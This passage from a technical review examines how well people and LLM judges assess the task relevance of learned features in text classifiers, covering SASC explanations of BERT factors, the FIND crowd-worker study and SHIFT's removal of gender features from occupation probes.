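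Factor 378 at layer 10 is a possible example. Its explanation changes from sports teams to "locations", even though Yun and colleagues found that factors fade gradually. Team names often include a city, so GPT-3 may have described the cities and missed the sport. Such a mistake would not affect the rate, because the judge could accept either explanation for AG News.

In the SST2 list, an inaccurate explanation may have hidden a relevant module. SASC explains factor 125 at layer 4 as science or mathematics. Yun and colleagues had labelled the same factor as a pattern in which a writer gives someone's name and career and paraphrases them. One of their examples describes what a reviewer wrote about an episode. Of the 200 words in context that most activated the factor at each layer, only 15.5% fitted the pattern at layer 4, but 99% did at layer 6.

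Text about critics' opinions is obviously related to film reviews. But the classifier selected the factor at layer 4, where the pattern was only beginning to form, so SASC may have described that layer correctly. Such a long pattern would also be hard for SASC to find in three-word sequences.

The Emotion list has a similar case. SASC explains factor 195 at layer 12 as "dates", but Yun and colleagues found that the factor responds to nouns in a row, and all 200 of its top examples at layer 10 fitted their description. A correct explanation would probably still look irrelevant to emotions, so correcting it would not change the rate. Better explanations would raise a low rate only where the module responds to something connected with the task.

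### Wikipedia phrases and tweets

SASC's phrases and the factors both come from Wikipedia text. Unlike tweets about feelings, news items resemble encyclopedia articles in style and are full of names, places and dates. A module may therefore respond to one thing in Wikipedia and another in tweets, and its explanation covers only what it responds to in Wikipedia.

Other research on BERT supports this concern. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose top sentences strongly suggested it stood for song titles, but this reading was misleading. The paper reports the same problem for linear combinations of activations, so it could affect transformer factors too. The paper recommends testing on several datasets. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns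 across four datasets.

A judge has no reason to connect the Emotion explanation "end in oss or osses" with feelings, because it describes a spelling. But the factor may still be relevant, since "loss" and "losses" fit the description and people write sadly about losses. Wikipedia has many other words and surnames with the same ending, which could have led GPT-3 to describe the letters instead of the meaning. Checking which tweets activate the factor would show whether it is relevant.

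A factor that responds to reviews may not help a classifier tell good reviews from bad ones. Yun and colleagues found a factor that responds to several adjectives in a row, as when a critic calls an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling". When they changed the adjectives in one such sentence, the response was 9.2 with other positive adjectives and 8.2 with negative ones. This factor would hardly help to separate film reviews by opinion, even though a person might call it relevant to them.

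The lists alone do not show how much the mismatch matters. In the test with artificial modules, an unsuitable text collection lowered the share of correct explanations by 21 percentage points. That is about a third of the gap between AG News and Emotion, but that gap measures relevance rather than correctness. Wikipedia also contains phrases about hatred, injury and error, and readers could connect SASC's explanations of those factors with both reviews and tweets.

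### Accidental words

A classifier that can choose from 19,500 modules will find some that match the labels by chance. For example, if a few tweets in the training data mention a lecture and most of them happen to be sad, a module for "lectures" becomes a spurious feature.

Several Emotion explanations seem to be about rare words, including "host", "ashore" and the name Seymour. Ranking modules by coefficient may favour these explanations, because a rare word makes up only a small part of the few texts it appears in, so its module needs a large coefficient to affect the classification.

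The overlap between the lists gives some evidence about which modules are accidental. Three factors appear in both the SST2 and the Emotion list, and their explanations describe errors, negative emotions and injury. Random draws of 17 and 23 distinct factors from the 1,500 would share about 0.26 factors on average. The AG News list shares no factor with either list, which suggests that these three are not just factors that suit any classification task.

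The same three factors were useful to two separately trained classifiers, one for film reviews and one for tweets, so a chance correlation is unlikely. This also suggests that the factors' explanations hold beyond Wikipedia. The three factors account for nine of the SST2 entries and five of the Emotion entries, which are most of the explanations in each list that a lenient reader would accept.

Many of the other 20 Emotion factors may be accidental, since most have explanations with no apparent connection to any feeling. But some, such as "Caution and being careful", could be specific to fear or surprise. Those factors would not appear in both lists because SST2 has no labels for these feelings.

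### Accuracy and relevance

The relevance rates do not follow test accuracy. SST2 has the highest accuracy, but its relevance rate is less than half that of AG News.

The accuracies are hard to compare because the datasets have different numbers of labels. One way to adjust for this is to ask how far each classifier gets from random guessing towards a perfect result:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (1 − accuracy of guessing)

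| | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Relevance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| AG News | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| SST2 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

After the adjustment, AG News ranks first, but all three classifiers are within seven points of each other, while their relevance rates differ by as much as 61 points. Emotion ranks slightly above SST2, though its relevance rate is lower.

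The Emotion classifier did well on new tweets. A word that matches a label only by chance in the training data should not help there, so most of the classifier's accuracy must come from real signals. Some of those may come from modules whose explanations are wrong or too literal. Others may come from modules outside the top 25, or from the few in the top 25 that clearly concern negative feelings.

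### Experiments that could separate the causes

Readers can estimate the effects of the cut-off, repeated factors and layers from the published results. The effects of label breadth and the match with Wikipedia are harder to separate, because AG News has both the broadest labels and the texts most like an encyclopedia. AG News is also the only one of the three tasks that sorts texts by subject.

To separate these causes, researchers could label each news item and tweet twice, once by topic and once by positive or negative tone, then train four classifiers and judge the explanations as before. If the kind of label matters most, the relevance rate should be high for topics and low for tone in both collections. If the mismatch with Wikipedia matters most, tweets should have a low rate with either set of labels.

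An easier test of breadth would use the existing AG News classifier. Each of its coefficients belongs to one label, so the judge could ask whether "activity or process" has to do with the label for which the classifier selected it, rather than with news in general. Vague explanations would be less likely to pass, and the rate would show how many of the 24 accepted explanations match a particular label.

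One could measure the effect of Wikipedia on the explanations by running SASC again on the 25 Emotion modules with phrases from tweets. The modules and the classifier would stay the same, so only a change in the explanations could raise the relevance rate. The phrases should come from tweets in general, not from the Emotion dataset.

New explanations could still be wrong, so they need testing on actual tweets, much as Huang and colleagues tested explanations of neurons. To test "end in oss or osses", one would collect tweets with such words and see whether the factor responds to "boss" and "cross" as strongly as to "loss". If it responds only to "loss", the explanation was inaccurate and the module is clearly connected with sadness.

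Testing whether chance word matches lowered the rate for Emotion would require a second set of labelled tweets from another source. Researchers would train a new classifier on these tweets and keep only the modules that both classifiers select. Modules that matched a feeling by chance should mostly drop out, while a module for loss should remain if it indicates sadness. Researchers could also rank the modules by coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the module's values, which gives less weight to rare words. If the relevance rate for Emotion rose sharply under that ranking, the choice of ranking would explain much of the original 35%.

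## Crowd workers judging the features of small text classifiers

Three years before the BERT experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked paid online workers to make a similar judgement. They published the question, the number of people who answered it and the rule for turning the answers into a decision, all of which are missing for the BERT experiment. They also switched off the features that the workers rejected and measured how the classifiers changed.

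In FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling), crowd workers looked at word clouds showing what activated each feature of a small text classifier. FIND involved no written explanations or language models, so the results provide little evidence about how well language models explain modules. They do show what can happen when someone acts on people's judgements of relevance.

### The classifiers and their word clouds

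The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over a text. Each had 30 filters, of which ten read two words at a time, ten read three and ten read four. A filter computes a response to every word sequence of its length, and the highest response in the text becomes the value of one feature.

The last layer turns the 30 feature values into class probabilities:

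p = softmax(Wf + b)

Here f is the list of feature values, W contains one weight for each feature and class, b contains one constant per class, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. A feature supports the class for which it has the larger weight. For example, one feature in a classifier of restaurant reviews had a weight of 0.137 for positive and −0.135 for negative. A value of 2 for this feature adds 0.274 to the positive score and subtracts 0.270 from the negative score, which multiplies the odds of a positive classification by about 1.7.

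Each word cloud shows the sequences from the training texts that gave a feature its value, with larger type for higher values. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found these sequences with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a value back through a network and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.

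A word cloud avoids one source of error in the BERT study, because no language model has to summarise the phrases. But the workers had to find the common pattern themselves. They also saw only phrases from the task's own training texts, so asking them about relevance to the task as a whole would have been nearly useless.

### Judging relevance to a class

The workers instead had to say which class a word cloud suggested. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then compared the answer with the class that the feature's weights supported. If the "love" feature supported negative reviews, it would fail this comparison, but a judge who asked only whether its word cloud related to sentiment would accept it.

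For restaurant reviews, the question had five possible answers. Ten workers answered it for each feature, and the feature's rating was their average score.

| Worker's answer | Score if the feature supports positive | Score if it supports negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 2 | −2 |
| Partially positive | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Partially negative | −1 | 1 |
| Mostly negative | −2 | 2 |

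One feature had weights of 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative, so it supported negative. Its average score was −0.7, because some workers thought its cloud looked positive. Ten answers that would produce this average are three "mostly positive", three "partially positive", two "neither" and two "partially negative":

(3 × −2 + 3 × −1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = −0.7

An average near zero could mean that the workers agreed the cloud was irrelevant, or that half of them chose one class and half the other.

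The workers were blinded, because the question did not tell them which class the feature supported.

In the experiments on bias and on unfamiliar data, workers could choose from only three answers: one class, the other class, or "it could be either". A feature stayed in the classifier only if the majority vote matched the class that its weights supported. If workers had answered at random, at most about a third of the features would have stayed. The BERT relevance rates have no such random baseline.

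### Disabling a feature

To disable features, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues added a mask Q to the last layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Q has the same shape as W, and its entries all start at one. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of Q. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero disconnects that feature from every class.

They then retrained W and b on the original training data, keeping the filters and the mask fixed. This differs from a simple ablation because the remaining features can partly compensate for the disabled ones. The classifier also learns again from the same labels, including any bias in them.

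### Whether the ratings predict usefulness

To test whether people can judge features from word clouds, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers on very little data, so that only some of the features would be good. They used 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories. For each dataset, they trained three classifiers from different random starting points and averaged the results.

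In the Amazon question, workers chose one of the four categories or "none". The score was the feature's weight for the chosen category, rescaled so that the feature's lowest weight became 0 and its highest became 1. An answer of "none" scored 0.

The 30 features of each classifier were ranked by rating and split into three groups of ten, which were then disabled separately and in pairs. The table gives the accuracy on 38,000 Yelp reviews and 20,000 Amazon reviews.

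| Features disabled | Yelp | Amazon Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | 0.825 |
| Best ten | 0.660 | 0.738 |
| Middle ten | 0.695 | 0.779 |
| Worst ten | 0.742 | 0.817 |
| Best and middle | 0.570 | 0.536 |
| Best and worst | 0.668 | 0.638 |
| Middle and worst | 0.694 | 0.750 |

On both datasets, disabling the best-rated features hurt accuracy the most and disabling the worst-rated hurt it the least, so the workers could evidently tell which features were useful. The Amazon result is more reliable, because accuracy there varied by about two points or less between the runs with a single group disabled.

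It is less certain that removing the worst features helps. Accuracy on Yelp rose by 2.2 points, but the standard deviation between runs was four to five points. Accuracy on Amazon fell slightly.

The Amazon results also show that poorly rated features can still be useful. With only the ten lowest-rated features active, the classifiers still got 53.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Disabling those ten lowered accuracy by less than one point when all the others were active, but by ten points when the ten highest-rated were already off. The low-rated features probably carried some of the same information as the highest-rated ones, so disabling them had little effect while the highest-rated ones were active.

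Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the test with bidirectional LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions. Each feature needed two word clouds, one for words that raised its value and one for words that lowered it. On Yelp, disabling the ten best-rated features reduced accuracy only from 0.794 to 0.791, while disabling the middle ten reduced it to 0.776. The ratings matched the features' importance better on Amazon, where the best ten mattered most and the worst ten least, though the differences were small. The paper suggests that the clouds may not have described these features accurately. If so, workers could not have judged the features reliably, however careful they were.

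### Gender bias in biographies

The next experiment used part of *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset that has become a common test of bias in classifiers. It contains 397,340 short biographies of people in 28 occupations, collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography opens with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which supplies the label. The classifier predicts the occupation from the rest of the text.

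Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A logistic regression on the words of the biographies recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women therefore made up 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised, so using it to find candidates would make the imbalance worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". This reduced the differences between men and women without much effect on overall accuracy, but large differences remained for some occupations. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier could still predict gender from the remaining text with an accuracy of 65.5% to 68.2%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender. So many words correlate with gender that deleting all of them would be impractical.

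For FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used 6,387 biographies of surgeons and nurses. They told the workers firmly not to treat gender words as a sign of either occupation. They measured bias with two numbers, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

FNED = |FNR − FNR_male| + |FNR − FNR_female|

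FPR, the false positive rate, is here the share of surgeons whom the classifier mistakes for nurses. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of nurses whom it mistakes for surgeons. The subscripts restrict each rate to texts that contain male or female words from a fixed list. Suppose the classifier mistakes 5% of all surgeons for nurses, but 1% in texts with male words and 20% in texts with female words. FPED is then 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19. A classifier with the same error rates for both groups as for all texts would score 0.

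The workers' answers led to the removal of 11.33 of the 30 features on average. Bias dropped considerably, with FPED falling from 0.250 to 0.163 and FNED from 0.338 to 0.149.

Some of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers had linked these clouds to the correct occupation, but the features could also carry gender bias. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore had one annotator go through all the clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent phrases included a gender word.

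This stricter policy removed 12 features on average. FPED fell further, to 0.118, and FNED to 0.085. Macro F1, a performance measure that weights both classes equally, fell from 0.950 in the original classifiers to 0.934 with the workers' choices and 0.933 with the annotator's. The annotator disabled only slightly more features than the workers, but apparently different ones.

### Abusive language and features that are relevant and biased at once

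The same procedure made the results worse on an abuse-detection task. The training data came from Waseem and Hovy's collection of Twitter posts labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues combined the racist and sexist posts into one abusive class. Classifiers trained on this collection tend to label harmless posts about women as abusive.

| Classifier for Twitter posts | Features disabled (of 30) | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
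|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| After the workers' answers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| After the stricter policy | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

After 12 features were removed based on the workers' answers, FPED rose by about 30%. FNED also rose slightly, but by much less than it varied between runs. The clearest change was therefore that the rate at which the classifier mistook harmless posts for abuse varied more with the gender they mentioned.

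Many of the remaining features responded to abusive phrases about women, such as "these girls are terrible", so the workers reasonably matched their word clouds with the abusive class. But a filter adds up the contributions of all the words it reads, so one that has learned this phrase may also respond, less strongly, to "these girls are wonderful". The feature would then help to detect abuse but also push harmless posts about girls towards the abusive class.

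These mixed features explain why bias remained, but not by themselves why it increased, since they had been in the classifier from the start. Retraining is a likely reason for the increase. After 12 other features were removed based on the workers' choices, the last layer had to fit the same labels with the remaining features, and it may have given the mixed ones more weight. Comparing their weights before and after retraining would test this.

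Workers also kept mixed features in the biographies, but the bias still fell. Perhaps more of the features they rejected there were about gender alone. A word cloud of phrases like "she is" and "she has" gives no information about surgery or nursing, so a worker who followed the instructions would answer "it could be either", which would remove the feature.

The stricter policy reduced both measures on the Twitter posts, but it caused a larger drop in accuracy. F1 for the abusive class alone fell from 0.682 to 0.614. Some of the disabled features detected abuse, and because the mask can only keep a feature or remove it entirely, disabling them removed that ability along with the bias.

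The policy also had the annotator look for gender words instead of judging relevance. Looking for gender words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem. Workers who judge relevance don't need to know this, which is supposed to be an advantage, but in this case it led them to keep the features that caused harm.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also ran these classifiers on Wikitoxic, a set of 18,965 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The workers' choices increased the gender bias there too. The stricter policy reduced FNED but left FPED close to its original value. Across the two datasets, it therefore reduced bias on three of the four measures. The Wikitoxic figures deserve less weight because the original classifiers were poor at finding abuse in those comments, with an F1 of 0.179 for the abusive class.

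A later survey of 15 studies on correcting language classifiers with human feedback is more favourable. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) write that FIND worked better on significant problems, such as gender bias in abusive language detection, than on less obvious ones. For that example, the claim holds only for the single annotator who searched for gender words, because the crowd workers' judgements increased the bias.

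### Classifying texts from another source

Relevance judgements worked better when the unwanted features had no real connection to the task. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20Newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions. A few frequent contributors had written many of the posts, so names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider became strong signals for atheism. A worker has no reason to connect these spurious features with either class.

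The workers' answers removed 14.33 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other posts from 20Newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on 1,819 web pages about the same two subjects. F1 for atheism rose by about 15 percentage points on the web pages. Testing only on 20Newsgroups would have made removing the features look like a mistake, because the names predict the label there.

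The other classifiers learned to tell positive from negative reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery on Amazon. The workers' answers led to the removal of six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews by parents. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. Average macro F1 across music, the mixture and Yelp restaurant reviews also rose.

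These gains are small. According to the original paper, this is because most of the features were already relevant, so there was little to repair. The survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also suggests an explanation, which is that an overview of a whole model, such as a set of word clouds, can hide less obvious problems from people inspecting it.

### How many features the workers rejected

The share of features that passed the workers' vote is the closest equivalent to a relevance rate. There is no such share for Yelp and Amazon Products, because every group in those two had ten features.

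| Training data | Classes | Features disabled (of 30) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Clothes | positive, negative | 6 | 80% |
| Biographies | surgeon, nurse | 11.33 | 62% |
| Twitter posts | abusive, not abusive | 12 | 60% |
| 20Newsgroups | Christianity, atheism | 14.33 | 52% |

Each average covers three classifiers, or 90 features. The difference between the biographies and the Twitter posts is only two features, but the difference between Amazon Clothes and 20Newsgroups is 25.

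The sentiment task comes first here and the topic task last, which is almost the reverse of the order for BERT, where news topics came far ahead of film reviews. The percentages are not comparable with BERT's, since the workers here saw all 30 features instead of those with the largest weights, and a feature also failed if they linked it to the wrong class. But the reversal counts against the idea that topic classifiers always have more relevant features than sentiment classifiers. 20Newsgroups came last at least partly because of its contributors' names, which reflect how the posts were collected.

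A high share also did not mean the remaining features were safe to use. The biographies and the Twitter posts had almost the same share, yet acting on the judgements lowered gender bias for one dataset and raised it for the other.

Judging features this way takes a lot of work. With ten workers per feature, a classifier with 30 features needs 300 answers. BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has 768 features before its final layer, so it would need 7,680. For such a model, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead. These are larger components that control how information passes between words, and there are fewer of them. But they are also more likely to combine several patterns, and the mixed features in the abuse classifiers had already been hard to decide about.

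## Removing gender features from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues also switched off the features that people judged irrelevant and measured how the classifier changed, but they used SAE features inside a language model. They released the method in 2024 and published it in 2025 under the name SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). SHIFT is for cases where the intended signal and an unwanted one both fit every labelled example, and nobody knows beforehand what the unwanted signal is.

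### Training data in which occupation and gender coincide

Marks and colleagues used texts from Bias in Bios, as FIND did, but trained the classifier only on those about male professors and female nurses. A classifier can fit such data by learning occupation, gender or a mixture of the two. To find out which it had learned, they tested it on equal numbers of texts about male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

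The language model was Pythia-70M, which is very small by current standards. The classifier was a probe on the model's second-to-last layer, trained on activations averaged over all tokens of each biography.

On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's occupation in 61.9% of cases and the person's gender in 87.4%. For male nurses and female professors, an answer can match only one of the two. If u is the share of male professors and female nurses whose occupation the classifier gets right, and v is the same share for male nurses and female professors, then

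occupation accuracy = (u + v) / 2

gender accuracy = (u + 1 − v) / 2

Solving these gives u = 99.3% and v = 24.5%. The classifier was almost always right about people who fitted the pattern in the training data, but it misclassified roughly three quarters of those who did not.

### Selecting features by their effect

The SAEs covered 16 places in the model, namely the input layer and three places in each of the first five layers. Each SAE had 32,768 features, so there were more than half a million candidates.

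To find the important ones, Marks and colleagues used the effect formula from the first section, which gives the change in m when a feature is set to zero. For m they took the classifier's loss:

m(x) = −log C(y | x)

Here C(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y for biography x. Suppose it gives the label "nurse" a probability of 0.9 for a female nurse's biography, but only 0.6 when a feature for "she" is turned off. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the effect is 0.41.

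Computing this exactly would mean running the model again for every feature. They estimated it from slopes instead:

effect ≈ (0 − a) × average of ∂m/∂a at 0, 0.1a, 0.2a, …, 0.9a

where a is the feature's normal value and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes with it. Using ten points allows for a slope that changes as the feature is turned down. (The formula in the paper adds the ten slopes without dividing by ten, which leaves the ranking the same.) They added up each feature's effects over all tokens of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the features above a threshold. This left 67.

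### What the judges saw

Marks and colleagues inspected all 67 features themselves. They judged 55 irrelevant to occupation and kept the other 12 (18%). One rejected feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to predict words such as "husband" and "née". One feature they kept was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

They used the activating passages and changed predictions described in the first section, rather than one-line explanations. The passages came from The Pile, a large general text collection.

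This protects the judgement from a bad summary. If GPT-3 had described the cities in a list of team names and missed the sport, a judge reading the list could still have noticed the sport. The judge can also see when a feature responds to two unrelated things, which a short explanation may hide. The changed predictions also help show what the feature does.

Some weaknesses remain. The passages are still those with the strongest activations, and they come from general text, so a feature might behave differently in biographies. People also misread examples. In a separate exercise, Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were. The raters often described the topic of the passages and overlooked grammar, for example by writing "text about politics" for a feature that responds to plural nouns.

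On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave an average of 81.5 to the 30 SAE features with the largest effect on the biography classifier, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features and 36.0 for neurons with large effects on the same classifier. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT with neurons but gave up because, for almost every neuron, they could not tell what it responded to and so could not judge its relevance.

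The judges also knew that gender was the unwanted signal, because they had built the training set around it. So the experiment does not test whether someone without this knowledge would have rejected the same 55 features.

### Accuracy after removing the features

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several other classifiers. Concept bottleneck probing classifies a biography using only how similar its activations are to those of 20 chosen words, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "grant". The two skylines use gender labels from the balanced set to choose 55 features or neurons to ablate. SHIFT does not have access to these labels. The oracle is a probe trained on occupation labels from the balanced set.

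In the table, gender accuracy should be near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The worst group is the one with the lowest occupation accuracy among the four combinations of occupation and gender.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
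| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ablating the rejected features raised occupation accuracy by almost 27 points and removed nearly all dependence on gender. The feature skyline, which selects features using gender labels, reached the same occupation accuracy, so the human judgements worked about as well as the labels.

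The three figures reported for the feature skyline can't all be correct, so SHIFT's apparent 13-point lead over it on the worst group may not be reliable. By the two equations above, the skyline's accuracy for male nurses and female professors averages 84.2%. Even if it were 100% for one of these groups, it would be 68.4% for the other, but the paper reports 62.9% for the worst group.

Retraining the probe on the original training data brought it close to the oracle. Retraining could have made the probe rely on gender again, because gender still predicted the label perfectly in those data. In FIND's abuse classifiers, retraining may have given more weight to the mixed features that workers had kept. In the occupation classifier, gender accuracy fell slightly further, so the remaining features probably carried too little information about gender for the probe to use.

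The experiment lacks a control that removes features at random. The judges rejected 55 of the 67 features, so removing 55 at random would also remove most of the gender features. On average, it would remove 45 of the features they rejected and 10 of the 12 they kept. Comparing SHIFT with this control would show how much of the improvement depends on judging each feature correctly.

### Why the relevance rate is low by construction

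The relevance rate of 18% is about half the rate for emotions in BERT, but the design of this experiment made a low rate almost certain. The classifier had mostly learned gender, and Marks and colleagues selected the features that affected it most, so an accurate judge would have to reject most of them as irrelevant to occupation.

The rate is therefore weak evidence about whether Pythia-70M represents occupations well. Selecting features by their effect on the oracle would probably give a much higher rate for the same task and language model, though Marks and colleagues do not report that rate. Most of the 67 features are like the dateline module in the newspaper example.

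The rate may also count the same signal several times. Many of the 67 features respond to gendered pronouns or names, and a pronoun can activate features at several of the 16 places. These repeats would lower the rate, unlike those in the AG News list.

### How much depends on single words

Gender is unusually easy to recognise in these biographies because pronouns and titles indicate it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) measured how well SHIFT worked with SAEs at different places in Pythia-70M, using a similar probe for professors and nurses and ablating gender-related features.

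| SAEs used | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Input layer and first five layers | 88% |
| Input layer only | 86% |
| First five layers only | 84% |
| One newer SAE (TopK) in the fifth layer | 90% |

Removing the input-layer features alone produced nearly all of the improvement, so recognising single words such as "she" was almost enough. But the result for the single TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active at a time, shows that removing gender late in the model can also work.

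A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that without the input-layer features, overall accuracy after SHIFT was 84%, but accuracy for the worst group dropped to 58.5%.

The post also describes a simpler solution, which is to delete pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and train a probe on an early layer of the same model. This probe classified occupations with 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT after retraining. A probe on the layer that Marks and colleagues used had an overall accuracy of 86.5%.

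Deleting gendered words worked less well for De-Arteaga and colleagues, but they were classifying 28 occupations. Telling professors from nurses is much easier because the two kinds of biography share little vocabulary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* therefore criticizes the dataset as too simple and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

SHIFT does not require anyone to identify gender as the problem first, as deleting gender words does. But a feature for "she" is among the easiest to judge, so success with such features gives little reason to expect good judgements on features that mix gender with occupation, such as FIND's feature for "his surgical expertise".

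### Replacing the person with a language model

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to use SHIFT to compare SAEs, but it would take too long for a person to read the features of each SAE, so they replaced the person with an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They also simplified the selection of features. Their probe sits directly on the output of a single SAE, so a feature's contribution follows from multiplication:

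attribution = (d · P) × (a₁ − a₂)

where d is the direction that the feature adds to the activations, P is the list of the probe's weights, and a₁ and a₂ are the feature's average values in the two classes. If one unit of a feature raises the probe's score by 0.3, and the feature averages 2.0 for nurses and 0.5 for professors, its attribution is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. A feature that is equally active in both classes gets an attribution of zero.

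The judge receives five passages that strongly activate the feature, taken from a sample of 10,000 web texts, with the active tokens marked and their activation values given. It also receives a list of words that the feature makes the model more likely to predict, and four worked examples of the rating task. The judge is prompted to summarise the passages in one sentence and the predicted words in another, discuss its decision briefly, and then rate how strongly the feature relates to each concept on a list. For the biographies, the list includes gender and occupations such as nurse, professor and architect.

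| Rating | Condition in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most of the examples and predicted words are clearly related to the concept |
| 3 | About half are directly related |
| 2 | Only some examples are directly related, and some more are distantly related |
| 1 | No example is directly related, but single tokens may be distantly related to the general area |
| 0 | No example is even distantly related |

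The judge writes a short explanation before rating, but it is also given the original passages, as the human judges were. Because it rates each concept separately, its ratings can show that a feature relates to both gender and nursing, which a single yes-or-no answer about relevance to occupation would hide.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the judge often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept. In SHIFT, such a mistake could remove a useful occupation feature. They therefore used a lenient standard and counted every rating of 1 or higher as related.

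Karvonen and colleagues also rated 60 examples by hand and compared their ratings with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would correspond to 72% and 79% agreement. They had revised the prompt after looking at the disagreements, so agreement on new features could be lower.

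### The score and its results

To compare SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement each one achieves:

score = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended label, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. All three come from balanced data. With the figures that Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT before retraining, the score would be

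(0.885 − 0.619) / (0.930 − 0.619) = 0.266 / 0.311 = 0.86

so SHIFT recovered 86% of the accuracy lost to the gender signal. For the neuron skyline, the score would be 0.44. If the biased probe is already almost as good as the oracle, small changes have a large effect on the score. With A_base at 0.90 and A_oracle at 0.93, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.33.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. Each row in the table shows the best result from any SAE, so a typical SAE would do worse.

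| Model and occupations | Occupation accuracy, before and after | Gender accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.77 → 0.52 |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 0.63 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.94 |

The Gemma results are reversed because Gemma's probes relied mainly on occupation, which left little gender bias to remove. Karvonen and colleagues therefore made gender the intended label and ablated the occupation features. A feature for nursing vocabulary then counted as irrelevant and a feature for "she" as relevant. The relevance rate for occupation can therefore be high or low with the same kind of training data, depending on which signal the probe picks up from the language model.

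The test also depends on the batch size used in training. With large batches, the predictions of Gemma's probe matched gender less than 55% of the time. Smaller batches made the probe learn more about both occupation and gender, so there was a gender signal to remove.

The second dataset consisted of Amazon reviews labelled by product category and sentiment. A probe trained on, say, positive book reviews and negative CD reviews cannot tell category from sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues left out Pythia-70M because its probes were poor at recognising product categories. For Gemma-2-2B, they plot the results and report the same general pattern as for the biographies, with newer types of SAE doing better than the standard type that Marks and colleagues used.

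### Selection with and without the judge

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version without a judge. They trained a separate probe to predict the unwanted label, such as gender, and ablated the features with the highest attribution to that probe. This takes seconds, whereas the judge has to read every selected feature.

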